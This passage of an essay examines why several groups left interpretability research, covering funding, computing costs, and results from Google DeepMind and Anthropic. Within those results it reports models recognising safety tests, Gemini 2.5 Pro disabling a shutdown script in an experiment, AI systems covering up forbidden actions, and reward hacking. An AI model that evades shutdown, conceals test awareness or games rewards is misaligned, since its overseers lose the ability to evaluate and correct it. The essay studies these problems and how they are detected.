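Money for the field followed, but slowly and for a narrower purpose. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) described a Schmidt Sciences pilot programme to the university's scientists on 25 March 2026, about 15 months after Apollo reported the commission and roughly a year after Apollo's interpretability team was gone. It is unclear whether the pilot grew out of Apollo's proposal, which does not seem to be public.

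Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project, for one to three years. Nonprofits could apply, and applicants could ask to use its computers instead of money for computing. Projects had to detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform methods that do not use a model's weights, much as Redwood's researchers had demanded in their debate with Nanda.

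Schmidt Sciences excluded research on methods without a clear application to deception, such as new training objectives for sparse autoencoders. It also excluded general-purpose auditing techniques. Apollo's parameter decomposition would probably not have qualified in its January 2025 form, when it worked only on toy models. Apollo's plan to look for flaws in existing methods would have fitted a little better, because Schmidt Sciences welcomed evidence that ordinary further training consistently beats steering based on interpretability.

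Schmidt Sciences offered much larger grants, of up to $5 million, in a broader call on trustworthy AI that closed the same month. It said that signs of meaningful progress in the interpretability pilot might lead to a significantly larger investment. Applicants were due to hear back in summer 2026. In late November, the news list on its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, still showed no awards from the pilot, though Schmidt Sciences may have made some without announcing them there.

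A month before the call, Eric Schmidt had joined the investors in Goodfire's $150 million funding round.

### What the money buys

On Manifund in 2023, Apollo estimated that each additional researcher or engineer would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including salary, benefits, visa costs and computing. Open Philanthropy's second grant to Apollo, which Good Ventures dates to May 2024, would therefore pay for between

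$2,178,700 / $250,000 ≈ 8.7

and

$2,178,700 / $150,000 ≈ 14.5

researcher-years, or about 9 to 15 people for one year. Since Apollo had 15 staff and was also doing evaluations and governance work, only part of this money could go to interpretability.

The table applies the same estimate to other sums.

| Source of money | Amount | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest project in the Schmidt Sciences pilot | $300,000 | 1.2 to 2 |
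| Largest project in the Schmidt Sciences pilot | $1 million | 4 to 6.7 |
| Apollo's May 2024 grant | $2.2 million | 8.7 to 14.5 |
| Goodfire's April 2025 round | $50 million | 200 to 333 |
| Goodfire's February 2026 round | $150 million | 600 to 1,000 |

The last two rows overstate Goodfire's advantage, because it is based in San Francisco, probably uses far more computing power and also has to build a product. But even if each of its researchers cost $1 million a year, the April 2025 round would pay for 50 researcher-years, three to six times as many as Apollo's grant.

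In 2023 Apollo thought it could productively spend $5–7 million in its first year and $10–20 million in its second. By that summer it had received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from other donors. Organisations seeking money have a reason to give high estimates, but Apollo had received less than half of even the $5 million.

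Low pay was another disadvantage. The leading AI companies paid two to ten times as much as Apollo. Apollo said a software engineer at Anthropic in London earned £250,000 to £420,000 before shares, more than the full cost of a researcher at Apollo. It hoped to narrow the gap to between 1.5 and 5 times.

Apollo recruited well despite the gap. All five people it hired in the second half of 2024 were its first choices, and its applicants had become more senior. Its London office may have helped. Tristan Hume, who supported a Manifund grant to Apollo, expected the office to attract talented people who would have trouble getting an American visa.

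Evan Hubinger, who also supported the grant, was more concerned that Apollo's recruits might otherwise have worked on safety at a large AI company, where they would have had better access to models. If so, a nonprofit adds most by hiring people the companies cannot or will not employ.

Short-term funding is probably a bigger handicap than low pay, at least for slow research. Apollo had about nine months of reserves in 2024. Its researchers began developing parameter decomposition around the middle of that year, and the team published its first decomposition of a nearly complete language model in May 2026. An organisation can start a two-year project without two years of cash, but its leaders need some confidence that donors will renew their support. Apollo told Manifund's donors that its small reserves made planning harder and put off experienced candidates.

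### Theory on toy models

The first stage of parameter decomposition was cheap. Braun and four colleagues at Apollo developed the method in roughly six months. If all five had worked on nothing else, the project would have taken 2.5 researcher-years and cost $375,000 to $625,000 by Apollo's estimate. A large AI company could easily have paid for this, so Apollo's main contribution was deciding to try it.

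This supports Hume's 2023 judgement that people outside a major AI company could make useful progress on interpretability without much computing power. Amodei made a similar argument in 2025. Searching for flaws in published explanations can also take little computing power, as FAR.AI showed when it tested Redwood's circuit in GPT-2 small.

Toy models are less useful for studying dangerous behaviour. Nanda pointed out that researchers can now directly study behaviours that weaker models did not show, such as recognising a safety test. A small network with known components may be good for checking whether a method works, but it cannot recognise a test in any interesting sense. If many of the most valuable problems now occur only in capable models, a nonprofit that can afford only toy models will miss them.

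### Large open models and shared tools

Small organisations can avoid part of this problem by using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from early 2026, gives a good idea of the cost of studying a large one. It describes how Goodfire's engineers recorded the activity at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They needed records for 3 billion tokens (short pieces of text), about half as many as in the English Wikipedia.

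They used ten machines with eight graphics processors each for six hours:

10 × 8 × 6 = 480 processor-hours.

At an assumed price of $5 per processor-hour, this would cost $2,400. Goodfire estimated that a more naive approach would take close to a week on the same hardware. A full week would cost about $67,000 at that price, still less than half of Apollo's lower estimate for a researcher's annual cost.

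The difference came from engineering. Software that runs large models quickly combines pieces of unrelated texts, cuts long texts into chunks and spreads the model over several processors. Goodfire's engineers modified such a program to copy the model's activity without delaying the model, then worked out which text each record belonged to. The records took up 33 terabytes. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on them and used its features to change the model's reasoning as the model wrote it.

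This calculation leaves out storage, training the autoencoder and failed attempts, and it covers only one layer. Still, it suggests that a nonprofit with a few million dollars can afford to work on large open models if it can hire engineers with the right skills. FAR.AI has used probes on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Transluce has worked on models with a trillion.

Not every group needs to repeat the engineering. Goodfire released two sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, alongside *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. It had already launched Ember in December 2024, an online service that let outside researchers examine models such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, announced in its *Fall Update* that it had added the same Llama model using Goodfire's autoencoder. It was the largest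 model on the site so far, but only about a tenth the size of R1.

Companies can also provide shared tools, sometimes before universities and nonprofits do. But a company may redesign or withdraw a free service when its customers want something else. Universities and nonprofits have less reason to do that, though they may run out of money.

David Bau of Northeastern University directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets outsiders examine a model's computations without a copy of its weights. In *AI Action Plan RFI*, Bau asked the US government for sustained funding for such systems and for dedicated computing resources. Small nonprofits could benefit greatly from such infrastructure, but few could run it on grants that last a year or two.

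### Auditing a frontier model

Researchers can learn how to build a lie detector using an open model, but to establish that a particular commercial model is honest, they need access to that model, which they cannot get with money alone.

Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability shows how much access matters. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model appeared to behave perfectly, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about being in a test, t, with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user, r. They then subtracted the difference from its activity h during the evaluations:

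h′ = h − c · (t − r),

where c sets the strength of the change. The model seemed to stop believing that it was in a test, so the evaluations became informative again. The method is little more than subtraction, and any small nonprofit could have carried it out if it had been able to work with Claude's internals.

Nanda's team has also studied transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 and found a lot of strange behaviour in them. Researchers outside Google would need the company's permission to see such records.

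One of Hubinger's two main reservations about Apollo in 2023 was that a small organisation might struggle to access the best models. He thought an agreement with the AI companies could largely solve this, and Apollo did reach such agreements. It tested OpenAI's o1 before release and later studied the hidden reasoning of other OpenAI models. But these projects mainly examined what the models did and wrote. OpenAI's November 2026 plan to have outside organisations assess its models from within goes further, but Apollo had become a company by then, and Goodfire, another assessor, had never been a nonprofit.

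Government rules could make access less dependent on such invitations. In December 2024 Apollo wanted to establish tests of models' internals as a useful and "eventually required" part of safety assessments. If governments required these tests, AI companies would have to let somebody run them, and nonprofits that had practised on large open models would have relevant experience.

An outside auditor would be especially useful after an alarming incident. Nanda imagines a model putting a serious security hole in important monitoring code. The model might have been confused or intended harm, and people may not respond properly until someone makes a rigorous case for what happened and why. The developer would have an interest in concluding that the model was confused. A nonprofit would be more credible if it did not rely on that developer for income or for access to the next model.

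## Whether these departures show that interpretability is too hard

Redwood, Conjecture and Apollo each gave up interpretability research within about two years of starting it. Concluding from this that the problem is intractable requires four assumptions.

1. The organisation left because of what it had learned about interpretability.
2. It had tried a fair selection of methods on suitable models.
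3. Researchers with more time, more money or better ideas would also fail.
4. The goal it gave up is the one that matters. An organisation can stop trying to understand whole networks and still think that simple detectors work.

No case meets all four conditions. Redwood's leaders left interpretability partly because of their own results, but those results came from GPT-2 small and smaller models, before researchers had done much work with sparse autoencoders on language models. Lee Sharkey's team at Apollo continued the same research at Goodfire, so it did not give up its goal.

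Young organisations also change course often, which makes any one departure weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small group has a 90 per cent chance of leaving within three years if a full understanding of networks is unachievable, and a 60 per cent chance if it is achievable but slow. One departure multiplies the odds that it is unachievable by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises a 50 per cent probability to 60 per cent. Three independent departures would multiply the odds by 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, raising the same 50 per cent to 77 per cent. The three organisations shared people and ideas, so their departures were not fully independent, and on these numbers the probability lies between 60 and 77 per cent.

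### Five explanations for leaving

An organisation might leave interpretability because its methods gave disappointing results, other work became more productive, others were already doing the research, it ran short of money or access, or its leaders thought there was too little time. The table rates how well the public evidence supports each explanation.

| Explanation | Redwood | Conjecture | Apollo |
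|---|---|---|---|
| Methods disappointed | Strong: its own explanations scored badly | Moderate: polytopes had little practical use, but autoencoders looked promising | Weak: one method failed, but a newer one was improving |
| Other work was more productive | Weak: AI control came after it had lost confidence | Moderate: its leaders preferred cognitive emulation, which had no results yet | Strong: evaluations had striking results and paying customers |
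| Others were doing the research | Weak: its leaders thought the work suited other people better | Weak: Anthropic was developing the same method | Weak: Goodfire could take on the team |
| Money or access ran short | Weak: no sign of a money problem, though the models it had were limited | Moderate: limited funds pushed it towards a single agenda | Moderate: short reserves and limited access to models' internals |
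| Leaders thought time was short | Weak: this mostly influenced what it did next | Strong, although they had thought so from the start | Moderate: Marius Hobbhahn made this argument, but not about Apollo's staffing |

Disappointment with the methods is the best-supported explanation only at Redwood. Conjecture's leaders expected powerful AI soon both when they chose interpretability and when they dropped it, so that belief cannot explain the change by itself, though it may have made them less patient with slow results. The explanation with the least support is that other groups were already doing enough of this research. Apollo had argued that the field needed another independent group a few months before its own interpretability team left.

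These explanations also affect one another. A disappointing method makes other projects look better, and slow progress is more disappointing to someone who expects dangerous AI in three years. Large AI companies have plenty of money and can examine their own models as closely as they like, so their experience can help separate a lack of funding or model access from the other explanations.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

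The main goals of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in 2024 were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them, according to the team's first progress update.

The team then tried them on a practical task, building detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*). Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training, and the team tested the detectors on jailbreaks absent from the training examples. They expected a detector based on a few understandable features to do well, because it seemed less likely to rely on accidental patterns in those examples.

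They were wrong. A plain probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the plain probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

One likely reason is that autoencoders lose information. A model's activity can be written as

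x = Df + e,

where Df is the autoencoder's copy and e is whatever the copy leaves out. A plain probe reads w · x = w · Df + w · e. If some of the evidence of harmful intent is in e, a detector that sees only the features f cannot use it. The team found support for this explanation when it trained a plain probe on the autoencoder's copy instead of the original activity, and the probe did worse on new jailbreaks.

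*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of conditions in which understandable features might help: few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Autoencoders did not consistently beat simple methods in any of them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers, who had wanted autoencoders to do better, described being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The two studies are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

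When a simple method works as well as an autoencoder, the autoencoder's success is less impressive, and problems that need interpretability are rarer than people thought. This is bad news for the field, but the tests mostly concerned properties that researchers could already name and illustrate with labelled examples, where probes are strongest. Probes also use a model's internal activity, so their success is not evidence against looking inside models.

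Apollo's Lucius Bushnaq had criticized autoencoders even earlier. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), he pointed out that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside the field missed this because papers reported the rise in loss on a linear scale, which hides how hard the last improvements are to achieve.

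A simple formula shows the problem. Suppose that a model's loss is

L = 1 + k · C^(−0.15),

where C is computing power, k is a constant and 1 is the lowest loss possible. These numbers are invented, but real models follow curves of roughly this shape. If the loss rises from 4.5 to 5.0, the part above 1 grows from 3.5 to 4, which is equivalent to losing a factor of (4 / 3.5)^(1/0.15) ≈ 2.4 in computing power. If the loss rises from 1.5 to 2.0, the part above 1 doubles, and the equivalent factor is 2^(1/0.15) ≈ 100.

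The same disappointing results led Bushnaq to look for a better method and help develop parameter decomposition, while Google DeepMind's team lowered its ambitions and made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team announced its pragmatic turn in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues said they had been disappointed by progress in ambitious mechanistic interpretability, their own and others', and listed several obstacles to complete reverse-engineering.

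- Networks seem to spread concepts across several layers as well as across neurons.
- Modern models write long chains of thought, use tools and hold conversations, so what needs explaining extends far beyond the prediction of a single word.
- The errors that dictionaries of features make when they copy a model's activity show no sign of going away.
- Networks partly repair themselves when researchers remove a component, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads.
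- Networks designed to be readable are still too expensive to build at the scale of the best models.

These are reasons to expect full reverse-engineering to take a long time, but they do not prove it is impossible. The team did not want everyone to stop trying. It called ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and thought most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere.

The team also changed course for a more positive reason, which is that the latest models behave in ways worth investigating. The team's main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which subtracting the direction for test awareness raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8 per cent. Anthropic's researchers had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

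The 8 per cent figure should be read with some caution, because changing a model's internal activity can cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it. Nanda and colleagues called this a core difficulty. Anthropic's researchers found that several of the directions they tried stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave worse, so the choice of direction mattered.

Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Nanda and colleagues no longer believe that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous.

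Like Hobbhahn's, their argument depends partly on time. They want their research to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value work that would help if very powerful AI arrives in two to five. Even if such AI were 20 years away, they would want frequent, measurable progress, because they think long-term research without clear milestones easily goes astray. A theorist could reply that some important ideas produce nothing measurable for years.

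### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's change is more surprising, because its leaders had long been among the strongest supporters of interpretability. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had previously pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Over the past year, the team had moved towards research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards newer ways of describing how models think.

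Lindsey's other reasons were mostly about demand for interpretability. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their chains of thought may catch less. Lindsey cites tests showing that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out why, and its interpretability team has spent much of its time investigating.

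This demand weakens one argument for leaving interpretability. When Hobbhahn put fundamental interpretability research in his less urgent layer in January 2025, he could rely on readable chains of thought. Examining models' internal activity becomes more useful as they write down less of their reasoning.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the computing power and access to models that Apollo lacked, and both still lowered their ambitions, so a lack of resources cannot be the only reason that researchers gave up on complete explanations. This also makes it harder to blame the nonprofits' departures on money alone.

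Resources may nevertheless have determined what happened next. Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept their interpretability teams and gave them different problems, using models whose internals only those companies could study. Apollo had little money in reserve and far less access to models, and it lost its team. With more money and access, it might have moved the team to studying test awareness or deception in leading models. More resources would not have saved Redwood's programme, since Redwood moved away from interpretability despite a recent general support grant.

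The companies' decisions are not entirely independent evidence either. Nanda had argued with Redwood's researchers about these same questions in 2023, and his team's main example came from Lindsey's team at Anthropic.

### The optimists' case

In his 2025 essay, Amodei compared interpretability to an MRI scan and bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. Anthropic's target for 2027 was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

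He had some evidence, because Anthropic's researchers had begun to trace how features combine into answers. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see "Dallas" activate "Texas", which then led to "Austin". In a separate exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a hidden fault, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. An ordinary search of the model's training data also worked well, so the exercise was weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appeared.

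Amodei was optimistic about the science, but his forecasts implied that interpretability might not be ready before powerful AI arrived. His estimate of five to ten years from 2025 meant 2030 to 2035, while he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He concluded that interpretability research had to go faster and that governments should use export controls to give it more time. As with Hobbhahn's argument, someone with this forecast could believe that interpretability is tractable and still leave it for work that would be ready sooner.

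In a 2025 essay, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey made a historical argument based on the work of the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who described how scientists work within a shared framework until it produces too many anomalies and a new one replaces it. The first wave of mechanistic interpretability had trouble explaining neurons with several unrelated meanings, so researchers turned to superposition and autoencoders. Autoencoders now have serious problems too, and Sharkey hopes that parameter decomposition can begin a third wave. Sharkey and colleagues had already concluded in their review that existing ways of splitting networks into parts lacked solid theoretical foundations.

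This history makes the recent disappointments look less final. But research programmes that eventually fail also accumulate anomalies, so researchers cannot use Kuhn's pattern to predict whether theirs will succeed.

Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons' responses have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related functions. After he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

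Cammarata acknowledges that the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is broadly right, researchers in 2022 were partly struggling with poor tools and badly designed networks, and their failures are weak evidence about what is possible now. His results do not answer Redwood's other complaint. Ryan Greenblatt had difficulty with "is" and "was" because the choice between them depended on a great many small effects, and a person can understand every neuron in a network without being able to follow how thousands of them combine. The Information reported that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, which suggests demand for the work but is not evidence about whether the theory is correct.

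Optimists can also object that treating departures as proof of failure may discourage new researchers. In a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement, one reader worried that the next generation of safety researchers would give up on scientific breakthroughs before learning what they were giving up. Another replied that some people sincerely expect more modest approaches to reduce the risk substantially. The first reader's worry is reasonable, because fewer people will attempt a problem that looks hopeless, and the resulting lack of progress will make it seem more hopeless.

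### Complete explanations and partial tools

People who disagree about whether interpretability is tractable often have different goals in mind. Progress towards fully explaining a large model has been slow, but tools that reveal something useful about a large model have improved quickly.

Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that in 2025 a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a model's response to a prompt of only tens of words. If 50 words take three hours and the effort grows only in proportion to length, a 5,000-word chain of thought would take 300 hours. AI systems may eventually do most of this analysis, but people would still need a way to check the explanations those systems produce.

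Some researchers at Anthropic are still working on complete explanations, using very small models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer to learn which connections between features matter, a problem that remains even with a perfect dictionary of features.

The difficulty comes from the limited number of dimensions that features share. If one part of a network writes a concept along the direction a, and another part reads a different concept along the direction b, the connection between them has strength

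a · b.

The overlap between two directions is zero only when they are perpendicular. If it is 0.1, the part of the network that reads the second direction picks up a tenth of the first concept's signal, even if the two are unrelated. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, so a map of the network will show huge numbers of connections that serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues scored connections by how much they affect the model's output and whether they help or harm its performance. If researchers can reliably identify the useless connections, they may be able to remove them and read what is left.

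Anthropic has made faster progress by translating a model's activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, V, learns to describe the model's activity h in words, and the other, R, learns to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training reduces the error

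‖h − R(V(h))‖².

This resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a written description instead of a list of features. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the discouraging study of autoencoder probes, was one of the three main contributors.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but they became more informative as it went on. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in simulated situations, such as one in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked such findings with other methods. AI agents with the descriptions were also better at finding deliberately planted faults than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing the faulty model's training data.

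Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. This is well short of Amodei's target for 2027, but far more than anyone could do with a commercial model when Redwood and Conjecture moved away from interpretability research.

Simpler tools have also improved. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an AI agent is cheating to get a reward and use little enough computation to run while the agent works. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in the result. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons in open models can detect harmful text without any extra training. The neurons were usually worse at this than classifiers trained on labelled examples,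 but they changed models' behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour.

Partial tools may still be unable to do what people originally wanted from interpretability. For example, researchers may want to know whether a model is reporting what it believes or what it expects people to believe. They can train a probe on questions whose answers people know, but on those questions the two are usually the same, so the probe may learn to detect either one. More questions of the same kind do not help. The difference matters most on questions that people cannot answer, where nobody can supply the correct labels. Researchers might have to understand how the model arrives at its answer to tell the two apart, even if they never explain the rest of the network.
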